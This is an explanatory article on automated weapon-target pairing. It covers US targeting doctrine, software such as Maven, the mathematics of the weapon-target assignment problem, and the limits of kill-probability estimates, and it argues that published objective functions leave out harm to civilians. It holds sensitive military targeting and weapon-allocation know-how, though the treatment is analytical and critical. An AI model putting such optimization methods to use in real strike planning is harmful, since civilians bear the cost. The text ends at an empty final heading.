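# Automated weapon-target pairing as a problem of specifying objectives

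## How a weapon is chosen for a target, and what a specification problem is

Weapon-target pairing is the choice of which weapon to use against which target. It is one step in what armed forces call targeting, which begins with a commander's aims and ends with an order to an aircraft, ship or artillery battery. Operations researchers have treated the choice as an optimization problem since the 1950s. Software has long done some of the calculations, and it now recommends pairings to military staffs in exercises and in war. Its developers must define in numbers what makes one pairing better than another. If this definition leaves out something that people want or that the law requires, the software has a specification problem.

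### From nomination to order

The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in September 2024, but the U.S. Marine Corps's *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) and the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) still use the six phases.

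In an invented example, intelligence analysts believe that an enemy brigade directs its units from a two-storey building in a town, across the road from a clinic. The commander has made enemy command posts a high priority, so a staff officer nominates the building as a target and opens an electronic folder on it. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means checking whether the building is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs make this check optional and want the agencies to save it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would overstretch them. The next step is validation, in which a board judges whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. If the board agrees that it would,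 the building joins a target list, perhaps with restrictions. The clinic belongs on a separate no-strike list.

The next step is weaponeering, which means working out which weapon, and how many, will produce a required level of damage on a target. The weaponeer starts from the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and the way the weapon would arrive, and a program predicts the result. Alongside the weaponeer, one specialist measures the exact coordinates of the aimpoint and another estimates harm to civilians. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the limits of the program's predictions. The predictions are averages over many repetitions and do not show what one bomb will do. They hold only for the conditions the weaponeer assumed, and small changes in those conditions can alter the results considerably. They also exclude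 whether the aircraft will survive long enough to release the weapon, which planners estimate separately.

A commander's staff normally wants several solutions for each target, which the Joint Chiefs expect to see "arranged in order of effectiveness". For the invented command post, with invented numbers, the list might look like this:

| Option | Chance of disabling the post | Estimated civilian deaths | Hours until the strike |
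|---|---|---|---|
| One large bomb | 90% | 6 | 3 |
| Two small missiles | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| Artillery | 60% | 3 | 1 |

The third column comes from collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. Every option needs its own estimate because the harm depends on the weapon and the time of day. Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2018) include a sample target card for a headquarters in Tripoli. The card names a bomb, lists a casualty estimate of "D:250, N:12" (evidently day and night) and adds the instruction "Night time attack only". For the same building and bomb, the daytime estimate is about twenty times the nighttime one.

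A military lawyer then advises on whether the options comply with the law, which among other things limits the civilian harm an attack may cause. But commanders and operators decide, and the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding by a numeric process or by casualty estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds a limit for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Below that level, as the U.S. Marine Corps describes it, staff sections argue over which of the weaponeer's solutions to use, and an officer with "engagement authority" settles any disagreements they can't resolve.

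The weapon that best suits the command post may already be assigned to another target. Planners therefore fit the day's targets, weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers into a single schedule. They call this allocation, and the schedule becomes an air tasking order. For planned air strikes, the cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of the flying day (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staffs run through similar steps within hours. The pairing can still change after this. The U.S. Air Force expects targeting specialists in flying units to "evaluate and optimize weapon-target pairing" for their own aircraft, and to send any change to the engagement authority before the mission. So people choose the weapon at least three times: at the weaponeer's desk, in the day's schedule and at the squadron. After the strike,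 analysts assess the damage and may recommend another attack.

### Finding, pairing, approving and guiding

"AI targeting" can mean any of four activities, and software has gone further in some than in others.

Finding targets means searching images, intercepted signals and reports for things that might be worth attacking. Computer vision already does some of this. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, puts a yellow box around possible targets in live video. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that the system has more than 100,000 users.

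Pairing a weapon with a target involves two different calculations. In the first, a weaponeer estimates how much damage a weapon would do to the target. American staffs have a standard program for this, and another for estimating civilian harm. The second calculation determines which of the available launchers or aircraft should carry out the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike. CSIS gives these quantities as examples, so the absence of civilian harm from the list is only weak evidence that the system can't display it.

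How far software can be trusted with pairing is in dispute. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists matching munitions with targets as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and assessing damage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing in July 2026, think AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably and would leave it to experienced people. But they consider allocation ideal for automation, because FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve a similar scheduling problem every day. The two accounts are compatible if the software proposes a match and a specialist checks it. The comparison with delivery firms is limited, though, because time, distance and fuel cover most of what such a firm cares about in a route but much less of what matters in a strike.

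A person with the authority to approve a strike decides whether to do so. U.S. policy requires humans to select all targets, Defense One notes. Once a human has approved, Maven passes the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in May 2026 that parts of the platform can run with an operator approving the target while the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In that case a person has approved the target, but it is less clear whether anyone has separately weighed the choice of weapon.

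Guiding the weapon means steering it after launch. This step has long been automated; early Tomahawk missiles navigated by matching stored maps to the terrain below. Good guidance cannot correct a bad pairing, since a missile can fly exactly where its crew sent it and still carry a warhead far too large for the street it hits.

### Five terms, on an ambulance service

The terms used to discuss specification are easier to learn from an example that doesn't involve weapons. Suppose a county judges its ambulance service solely by the share of calls that a crew reaches within eight minutes. That share is the *objective function*, the formula whose value an optimizer tries to maximize or minimize. (Soldiers use "objective" for the aim of an operation, which often causes confusion.) The county wants fewer people to die or suffer lasting injury. Response time is a *proxy* for that goal, a measurable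 quantity that the service optimizes in place of what people actually want. It is a good proxy when a patient's heart has stopped, but a poor one for an injury like a broken wrist, where a few minutes rarely change the outcome.

The service has ten ambulances and gets 100 calls a day, 90 from the town and 10 from outlying villages. With two ambulances in the villages, crews reach 72 town calls and 6 village calls in time, a score of 78%. With all ten in town, they reach 81 town calls and no village calls, a score of 81%. The second roster scores higher, although every villager who calls now waits half an hour.

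A *constraint* would have prevented this. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its score on the objective. The county could require that no caller wait more than twenty minutes. In symbols, the service then looks for the roster *x* that gives

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w(x) \le 20,$$

where *f(x)* is the share of calls reached in eight minutes and *w(x)* is the longest wait in minutes. The all-town roster has *w* = 30 and drops out before anyone looks at its score.

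*Misspecification* is a gap between the written objective and constraints and what the people responsible want or are obliged to do. For example, if a statute requires the county to serve the villages, the all-town roster is wrong even if officials don't care about the villagers.

The eight-minute score might do little damage for years while a dispatcher is choosing among two or three customary rosters, because the dispatcher would never think of abandoning the villages. A program that compares a million rosters using the same score will find that option, along with odder ones, such as sending a paramedic on a motorcycle who arrives within eight minutes but cannot carry anyone to hospital. The program applies more *optimization pressure*, which is how thoroughly a process searches for options that score well on the objective it was given.

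### The same gap in the choice of a weapon

In American doctrine for matching weapons to targets, the Joint Chiefs want staffs to use their forces as efficiently as possible, with enough force for the desired effect, "while minimizing collateral damage and waste of resources". An experienced staff can work with that guidance, but a programmer cannot, because it sets several goals and gives no rule for when they conflict. In the table above, for example, the bomb ranks best on the chance of success, the missiles on civilian deaths and the artillery on speed. A commander can weigh all the columns against each other, but when a program puts one option at the top, someone has already set the weighting, even if only by choosing which column to sort by.

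The U.S. Air Force has a version of this worry, warning that targeting cut off from the commander's aims becomes "target servicing", a matter of "simply matching available resources to those targets". A staff can do that efficiently without achieving anything the commander wanted.

The thesis to test is that automated pairing has the same fault in a more serious form. A pairing tool optimizes what can be counted, such as the chance of damage, the minutes to impact and the munitions left in stock. Law and ethics also require things that are hard to count, above all a judgment on whether the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. If the thesis is right, bad pairings should occur even when the data are accurate and everyone involved means well, and they should get worse as tools search harder, unless someone fixes the formula. Some things that are hard to count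 may become easier to count, however. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Palantir has demonstrated software that combines several sources to judge whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target building. Better counts of people would narrow the gap, but people would still have to judge how many deaths are too many.

Bad outcomes have two other possible explanations. The first is faulty data, where a sound formula is given wrong facts. After a U.S. missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, Defense One reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The second is deliberate policy, where leaders decide to accept a great deal of civilian harm and the software carries out that decision.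 The formula then matches what its owners wanted, and any failure to meet their legal obligations is a choice rather than an oversight. Better records would fix the first problem, but the second requires different orders. Rewriting the objective and its constraints would be the main repair only if the thesis holds.

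## The weapon-target assignment problem in mathematics

Operations researchers study what military planners call allocation as the weapon-target assignment (WTA) problem. They take the weaponeer's damage estimates as inputs and look for the best way to divide a limited stock of weapons among many targets. They write their objective functions in full, so anyone can check what they include.

### The standard formula

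Suppose a force has *m* types of weapon and faces *n* targets. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state the problem as

$$\min_x \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij} \le W_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where every $x_{ij}$ is a whole number, zero or more. The symbols have these meanings:

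- $V_j$ is the value of target *j*, a number that planners choose to express how much its destruction is worth.
- $q_{ij}$ is the chance that target *j* survives one weapon of type *i*. It equals $1 - p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability (Pk), an estimate that comes from tests and damage models.
- $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type *i* that the plan sends to target *j*. These are the only numbers the program can change.
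- $W_i$ is the stock of weapons of type *i*.

The sign ∏ means "multiply together", so the product is the chance that target *j* survives every weapon the plan assigns to it. Multiplying by $V_j$ gives that target's expected surviving value, and the sum adds this up over all targets. Since the total value of the targets is fixed, minimizing the expected surviving value is the same as maximizing the expected value destroyed. The scores below count destroyed value.

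Repeated shots at one target bring diminishing returns. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and each missile has a 0.8 probability of destroying it. The first missile destroys 8 points of value on average. The second matters only if the first missed, which happens 20% of the time, so it adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The third adds 0.32. This arithmetic assumes each missile hits or misses independently of the others. If they all carry the same wrong coordinates and the first misses, the second will probably miss too, so the arithmetic overstates the value the second missile adds.

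Diminishing returns favour spreading shots across threats. Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that if all the interceptors are alike and all the incoming threats are alike, the best plan spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible. With four interceptors, each with a Pk of 0.5, and two threats, an average of 0.5 threats get through if two interceptors are assigned to each threat, 0.625 if the split is three to one, and 0.63 if each interceptor picks a threat at random.

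### Two weapons and two targets

When the weapons and targets differ, the best plan is harder to guess. Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. The force has one large weapon, with a Pk of 0.9 on A and 0.8 on B, and one small weapon, with a Pk of 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B. Each weapon can go to A, go to B or stay unused, which makes nine plans. Their expected destroyed values are:

| | Small weapon on A | Small weapon on B | Small weapon unused |
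|---|---|---|---|
| Large weapon on A | 9.8 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Large weapon on B | **12.8** | 5.52 | 4.8 |
| Large weapon unused | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0 |

Sending the large weapon to A and the small one to B scores 10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.6 = 12.6. The reverse scores higher, at 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8 = 12.8. Sending both weapons to A leaves B untouched, and A survives only if both miss. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the plan scores 10 × 0.98 = 9.8.

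The winning plan assigns the stronger weapon to the less valuable target because switching from the small weapon to the large one adds more expected value there. The switch raises the Pk on B by 0.2, which is worth 1.2 points, but raises the Pk on A by only 0.1, which is worth 1 point.

The margin is small and depends on the values assigned to the buildings. If B were worth between about 1.3 and 5, the large weapon would go to A and the small one to B. If B were worth less than about 1.3, both weapons would go to A. The assignment can therefore change because someone enters a different value for B, even when the weapons and buildings stay the same.

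### Searching for the best plan

*A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) brought the model into operations research. Manne noted that it resembles the problem of assigning people to jobs. The target problem is harder because the effects of several weapons multiply instead of adding, but Manne showed that linear programming, a method for problems made up of straight-line relationships, usually comes close to the answer. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959), written at Lockheed's missile division, defined the best assignment as the one with the greatest expected value of targets destroyed, which is still the standard objective.

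Ahuja and colleagues build on a reformulation that Manne credited to the mathematician George Dantzig. It uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Against target A, the large weapon contributes −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and the small one −ln 0.2 = 1.61, for a total of *y* = 3.91. A's expected surviving value is then 10*e*⁻ʸ, or 0.2. Because the contributions add, the only curve left is *e*⁻ʸ, which a program can approximate with short straight lines. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Norkin (2026) uses one set of lines below the curve and another above it, so the true answer lies between the two results.

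In 1986 S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance of any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them. The number of possible plans grows rapidly, from nine for two weapons and two targets to 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, for twenty different weapons and twenty targets. According to Ahuja and colleagues, no exact method in 2003 could solve even a problem of that size. The problem is much easier when all the weapons are identical or when each target can receive at most one weapon.

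Exact methods avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups of them, a technique called branch and bound. Suppose a program has found the 12.6 plan above, which leaves 3.4 of the 16 points surviving. For the three plans that leave the large weapon unused, it calculates an optimistic estimate by letting the small weapon hit A and B at the same time. Even then 2 points of A and 2.4 points of B survive, 4.4 in all, so none of the three plans can beat 3.4 and the program drops them together. With better estimates of this kind, Ahuja and colleagues solved problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly. They also found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds.

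Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, have since reported a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and finds exact solutions in seconds to some problems that used to take hours. The program starts with a few packages, each a set of weapons for one target, and adds a new one only if it could improve the plan, so it never has to list every possible package. This is consistent with the problem being NP-complete, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and many others turn out to be manageable.

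Extra constraints can undo the gain. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, used a general-purpose solver to plan a defence against incoming missiles, which took 0.1 seconds for 6 missiles and 2.4 seconds for 12. When they also required that interceptors neither collide nor home in on each other, the solver took three hours for 6 missiles and more than eight hours for 12. It found its answers within 100 seconds and 15 minutes, respectively, and spent the rest of the time trying to prove that no better ones existed.

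A staff under attack can't wait for proof that a plan is optimal, so many programs use heuristics, which look for a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. The simplest is the greedy rule, which repeatedly makes the single assignment that adds the most. In the two-target example, it first assigns the large weapon to A, which adds 9, and then the small one to B. The total is 12.6, which is 0.2 below the optimum. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018), which isn't about weapons, describes a 1978 theorem that the greedy result is worth at least half the optimum if returns diminish and each item can go to only one place. The standard formula meets both conditions.

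*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the greedy rule to a network of launchers or drones with no central computer. Each one calculates how much its own weapon would add and bids that amount, and they exchange bids until they agree. One reason the paper gives for using a heuristic is that exact methods are impractical for large problems with several objectives. Bertsimas and Paskov's results make that claim hard to defend for the standard formula.

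Evolutionary algorithms keep a large population of plans, combine and alter them at random, and keep those that score well. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology and Tsinghua University, describes an algorithm that runs such a search on a graphics processor with a ten-second time limit. It evolves one population under the problem's constraints and another without them, which lets the second move quickly towards high-scoring plans. The algorithm beat five rivals in nine of ten missile-defence scenarios.

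With a learned policy, most of the search happens during training. Developers train a neural network on many simulated engagements, and it can then produce an assignment almost at once. Huang and colleagues doubt that such networks are reliable in situations unlike those they were trained on. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, add in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that people can't easily interpret them.

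Autenrieb and Ostermann instead give the job to a large language model, in simulation. At set times, their program sends the model the positions and speeds of interceptors and threats along with the priorities of the things it must protect, and the model returns an assignment. They did this to get rid of numerical weights, which they consider brittle because weights that suit one scenario may not suit the next. In the conventional method they compare it with, each pairing has a cost

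$$c = w_d \times \text{distance} + w_v \times \text{relative speed} + w_\theta \times \text{threat priority} + w_\psi \times \text{mission relevance},$$

and a program minimizes the total. All the weights are positive. The formula therefore works only if a more urgent threat gets a *smaller* priority number. A programmer who rated threats from 1 (minor) to 10 (grave) would be steering interceptors towards the minor ones. The language model avoids that particular trap, but it still has to trade distance against priority somehow. The trade-off now depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's training, so there is no longer a formula in which a reviewer could spot the mistake.

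### Variants of the problem

The standard formula is static, meaning that the force knows every target and fires everything in one volley. In the dynamic version, the force fires, looks at the result and fires again, which saves ammunition. Three small missiles fired at target A in one volley have a 99.2% chance of destroying it. Firing up to three one at a time, and stopping after a hit, gives the same chance but uses only 1.24 missiles on average.

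A dynamic problem also requires defining what counts as doing well over time. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a defender who can fire a fixed number of interceptors per round. They compare three objectives: minimizing the expected time until every threat is gone, maximizing the chance that all are gone by a deadline, and maximizing the number of shots that were needed before the deadline. Spreading fire evenly is best on all three if the threats are equally hard to stop, but otherwise the objectives can call for different plans. Chen and colleagues recommend the second objective for situations like that of a ship that sinks if a single missile gets through, because reliably stopping most of the missiles would not save it.

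The standard formula is also target-based, meaning that it puts values on the things a force wants to destroy. An asset-based version puts values on the things a force wants to protect. Much of the literature takes this defensive view, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. A common form is

$$\max_x \sum_{k} A_k \prod_{j \in G_k} \Big( 1 - r_j \prod_{i} q_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}} \Big),$$

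where $A_k$ is the value of asset *k*, $G_k$ is the set of missiles heading for it, and $r_j$ is the chance that missile *j* destroys the asset if nobody stops it.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose two missiles are heading for each of two airfields, a single hit will destroy an airfield, and the defender has two interceptors with a Pk of 0.8. If every missile has the same target value, the target-based formula gives the same score to defending one airfield with both interceptors, one per missile, and sending one interceptor to each airfield, because both plans destroy 1.6 missiles on average. But sending one to each airfield loses both airfields, because a second missile gets through unopposed at each. Using both interceptors at one airfield has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of saving it. The first interceptor achieves nothing without the second, so returns don't diminish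 and the theorem about greedy rules no longer applies.

Multi-objective versions keep several scores apart. Norkin treats the cost of the weapons as a second objective beside the value destroyed. In the two-target example, suppose the large weapon costs 5 and the small one costs 1, in the same units as target value. For each level of spending, the best results are:

| Plan | Cost | Value destroyed |
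|---|---|---|
| Fire nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Small on A | 1 | 8.0 |
| Large on A | 5 | 9.0 |
| Small on A, large on B | 6 | 12.8 |

These four plans form the Pareto front, meaning that no plan does better than any of them on one goal without doing worse on the other. Each of the other five plans is worse than some plan on the front. The program can find the front by solving the problem repeatedly under different spending limits, but a person still has to choose a plan from it. The designer can instead subtract cost from value and have the program choose the plan with the highest score. The scores, in the order of the table, are then 0, 7, 4 and 6.8, so the best plan fires only the small weapon.

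For targets that the force must hit with near certainty, Norkin also sets a minimum kill probability as a constraint. If the commander requires at least 85% for target A, the 12.8 plan is ruled out because it gives A only 80%, and the 12.6 plan becomes the best choice. Another of Norkin's objectives is the chance of hitting every target. In the two-target example, maximizing it gives the same plan as the standard formula, with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If B were worth only 1, it would still give that plan, but the standard formula would assign both weapons to A, leaving no chance of hitting B.

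### Why restraint earns nothing

In the table of nine plans, the score never rises when a weapon moves to the "unused" row or column from the target where it does the most good. The same holds for any number of weapons and targets. Take a plan that leaves a weapon of type *i* unused, and let $s_j$ be the chance that target *j* survives the plan. Sending the spare weapon to target *j* reduces the expected surviving value by

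$$V_j \, s_j \, p_{ij}.$$

None of these three numbers can be negative, so the extra shot never makes the score worse, and it improves the score if all three are above zero. There is therefore always a best plan that fires every weapon. If every target has some value, and every weapon has some chance of killing its target but is never certain to, then every best plan fires every weapon.

The stock constraint is only an upper limit, so a force may hold weapons back, but doing so never raises the score. Each additional weapon fired at a target adds less than the one before, but never lowers the total. A tenth small missile at target A adds about 0.000004 points, and a program that maximizes the score will fire it unless using it elsewhere would add more. A human planner would have stopped long before, because of considerations such as the missile's price, the next day's fighting or the people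 living nearby. The Joint Chiefs ask staffs to avoid waste and minimize collateral damage, but the formula includes neither aim.

The asset-based formula and the chance of hitting every target can both only rise as kill probabilities rise. A cap on weapons per target prevents extreme overkill, but surplus weapons go to other targets, and the total number of shots falls only when every target has reached its cap. A dynamic model can assign some value to an unfired weapon, but only because it can be fired later.

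To make holding fire score better within a single volley, the designer has to add a penalty for each shot. The penalty could represent the weapon's cost or the harm the weapon does.

### What published objectives count

*Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) describes a U.S. Navy model whose objective came from interviews with the officers who coordinate missile strikes, their commanders and senior naval officials. The interviews produced eight goals, ranked by priority. The program should leave as few tasks as possible without a missile, avoid ships busy with something else, and use up the missiles of ships about to leave the region. It should also even out the missiles remaining across the fleet, spread both the main and the backup tasks over many ships, avoid using a more capable missile than a task needs, and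 keep a strong salvo ready for the next strike.

| Model | What the objective counts | What can favour leaving a weapon unfired |
|---|---|---|
| denBroeder and colleagues | Value of targets destroyed | Nothing |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Surviving target value | Nothing |
| Newman and colleagues | Unfilled tasks, use of ships, remaining missiles | Later strikes, but only after the program has filled as many tasks as it can |
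| Shin and colleagues | Surviving value on a logarithmic scale, plus the largest single surviving value | Nothing in the objective; a constraint allows two weapons per target |
| Huang and colleagues | Surviving targets; weapons used | Saving weapons |
| Autenrieb and Ostermann | No fixed formula | Nothing; every interceptor must have a target |
| Chen and colleagues | Time to clear all threats, chance of meeting a deadline, or shots needed | Nothing; the defender must fire every available interceptor each round |
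| Norkin | Value destroyed or chance of hitting all targets, with weapon cost as an option | Weapon cost, where the designer includes it |
| Mammadov and colleagues | Surviving target value plus weapon cost | Weapon cost |

The unusual objective in Shin and colleagues' model shows how a shortcut can change what a program optimizes. They added up the logarithms of the surviving values, which keeps the problem linear but removes diminishing returns, because the second weapon on a target counts for as much as the first. Two weapons on one target then score the same as one on each of two identical targets, although the second plan destroys more. Shin and colleagues saw that the sum alone could concentrate weapons on a few targets, so they added the largest surviving value as a second term to spread the weapons out.

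None of the nine objectives has a term for harm to civilians, although other researchers have built models that include one. The sample is small and weighted towards missile defence, where the targets are in the air and falling debris is the main danger to people below. In the Tomahawk model, commanders have already chosen the targets, and the program mostly decides which ship fires. The omission is also less serious if staff have already estimated the harm from every pairing and removed the unacceptable ones. It matters when the program can swap weapons after that check, or when the check covered the target but not each weapon that might hit it. If target B in the example stood next to a clinic, under the standard formula the large weapon would still be moved there for a gain of 0.2 points.

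Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that "advanced WTA algorithms minimize collateral damage" by allocating resources well and increasing precision. Their objective adds surviving target value to the cost of the weapons, so any reduction in civilian harm would have to be a side effect, for example because costly weapons stay unfired. The cost term can also increase civilian harm, because it measures what a weapon costs its owner. Suppose the large weapon in the two-target example is an unguided bomb that costs 1 and the small one is a precise missile that costs 5. After subtracting costs, the best plan is to drop the bomb on A and save the missile.

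## What a kill probability measures

Every score in the two-target example depends on four kill probabilities. Each probability holds only under the conditions that the weaponeer assumed, and the standard formula has no term for those conditions.

### How analysts build the number

A kill probability (Pk) is the chance that a weapon causes a defined level of damage, assuming that the planner has correctly identified and located the target and that the crew releases the weapon under stated conditions. It also depends on the analyst's models of accuracy and weapon effects. A hypothetical rocket might have a 0.9 chance of silencing a radar for a day and a 0.5 chance of wrecking it beyond repair, so "a Pk of 0.9" means little without a stated level of damage.

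The calculation combines where the weapon lands with what it does there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew fires a missile at a parked truck:

| Distance from the truck | Chance of landing there | Chance of disabling the truck from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 5 to 15 metres | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Over 15 metres | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The products add up to a Pk of 0.70. Analysts usually replace the three bands with smooth curves:

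$$P_k = \int_0^\infty D(r)\, f(r)\, dr,$$

where *r* is the miss distance, *f(r)* describes how likely each miss distance is, and *D(r)* is the chance of a kill at that distance. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, calls *D* the damage function and notes that analysts find it through some mix of theory and experiment. The method assumes that a shot either kills the target or leaves it unharmed. Washburn admits that this is often unrealistic, but practically all analysis rests on it.

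For a large target such as an airfield, Pk can instead mean the average share of the target's value that the attack destroys. A Pk of 0.7 might then stand for a 70% chance of closing the airfield or for the destruction of 70% of its value every time, and the difference matters to a commander who needs the runway shut. Some figures also include the chance that the weapon works at all. If one missile in ten never leaves the launcher, the 0.70 for the truck drops to 0.63.

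### What the number leaves out

The U.S. military has hit the wrong targets with weapons that worked. In 1988 the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people on board. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) cites the case as a warning about relying on memory in combat, since radar tapes contradicted what the officers recalled. In 1999 the U.S. military bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav army headquarters. *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (Dillenburger, 2012) mentions this case.

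An obvious repair is to multiply Pk by the chance that the identification is right. Suppose a building is worth 10 if it is a command post, analysts are 80% sure that it is, and the weapon has a Pk of 0.9. The adjusted score is 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2. But this treats a strike on the wrong building as a wasted bomb, worth zero. If the alternative is that the building is a school, and a planner sets the loss from destroying it at 50 (an arbitrary figure), the expected result is

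$$0.9 \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 50) = -1.8.$$

A more effective weapon makes this plan worse, because a higher Pk multiplies the loss as well as the gain.

Pk also doesn't measure whether destroying the target will achieve anything. An estimated 90% chance of disabling the command post would be just as accurate if the brigade staff had a second headquarters ready.

The Pk also doesn't measure damage to anything other than the target. If every distance in the table for the missile and the truck is doubled, the missile is half as accurate and its effects reach twice as far. The Pk is still 0.70, but the area in which the missile can do damage is four times as large. A program that scores plans by Pk alone rates the two missiles equally. Dillenburger, a U.S. Air Force major, therefore used separate functions for damage to the target and damage to surrounding objects. The best aimpoint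 changed considerably with the choice of damage function.

### Shots that fail together

The standard formula treats shots as independent, so two shots that each have a kill probability of 0.7 have a combined kill probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Washburn separates errors that vary from shot to shot, such as a marksman's trembling hand, from errors that all the shots share, such as a mistake about the target's location. When the shared error dominates, the shots land close together but away from the target.

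Suppose the coordinates are wrong with a chance of 0.2, and every shot misses when they are. If a single shot still succeeds 70% of the time overall, it must succeed 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5% of the time when the coordinates are right. The chance that *n* shots kill the target is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.125ⁿ):

| Shots | If failures are independent | If wrong coordinates defeat every shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
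| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The second column never exceeds 0.8. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses the same form for interceptors, multiplying the chance of no shared failure by the chance of a kill in that case. Firing more interceptors improves only the second factor. The two-shot figure of 0.79 holds only if the 0.7 comes from a record of shots that includes those with bad coordinates. If the 0.7 comes from a model that assumes correct coordinates, the true two-shot figure is 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.73.

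This changes which plan is best. Suppose one missile is already going to a target worth 10 points, a second target is worth 2.5, and each shot has an overall Pk of 0.7. If failures are independent, a second missile adds an expected 2.1 points at the first target and 1.75 at the other. If part of the failure risk comes from wrong coordinates, which would defeat every shot at the first target, the second missile might add only 0.875 there. A program using the standard formula would still send it to the first target, where it would add half as much as at the other.

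A shared failure occurred during the 1991 Gulf War, when a battery of Patriots, American air-defence missiles, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, attributed the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours of operation, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky, so more interceptors would not have helped.

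America's defence against long-range missiles raises the same problem. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) says its claimed effectiveness in the "high 90s" depends on firing four interceptors at each target. If failures are independent, four interceptors with a Pk of only 0.58 each would have a 97% chance of at least one hit. But a 10% chance of a fault shared by all four would cap that figure at 90%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a test failure reportedly caused by a battery problem that was apparently common to every interceptor of both types then in use. Earlier tests under easier conditions had not revealed it.

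Assuming independence can also be wrong in the other direction, because a first hit may weaken the target. Chircop and Kachoyan (2018), in *Damage accumulation and probability of kill for gun and target engagements*, point out that the two common methods for gunfire each contain a hidden assumption about this. One treats every hit as an independent chance of a kill, and the other fixes the number of hits a kill requires. If a boat takes three hits to sink on average, the first method gives a 56% chance that it has sunk after two hits, and the second gives zero.

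A shared failure is easy to add to the formula, but its probability is hard to estimate. Missile tests on a range can reveal a faulty battery, but they can't show how often intelligence officers will supply the wrong coordinates in a war, because the testers know where they put the target.

### Predicted and achieved kill rates

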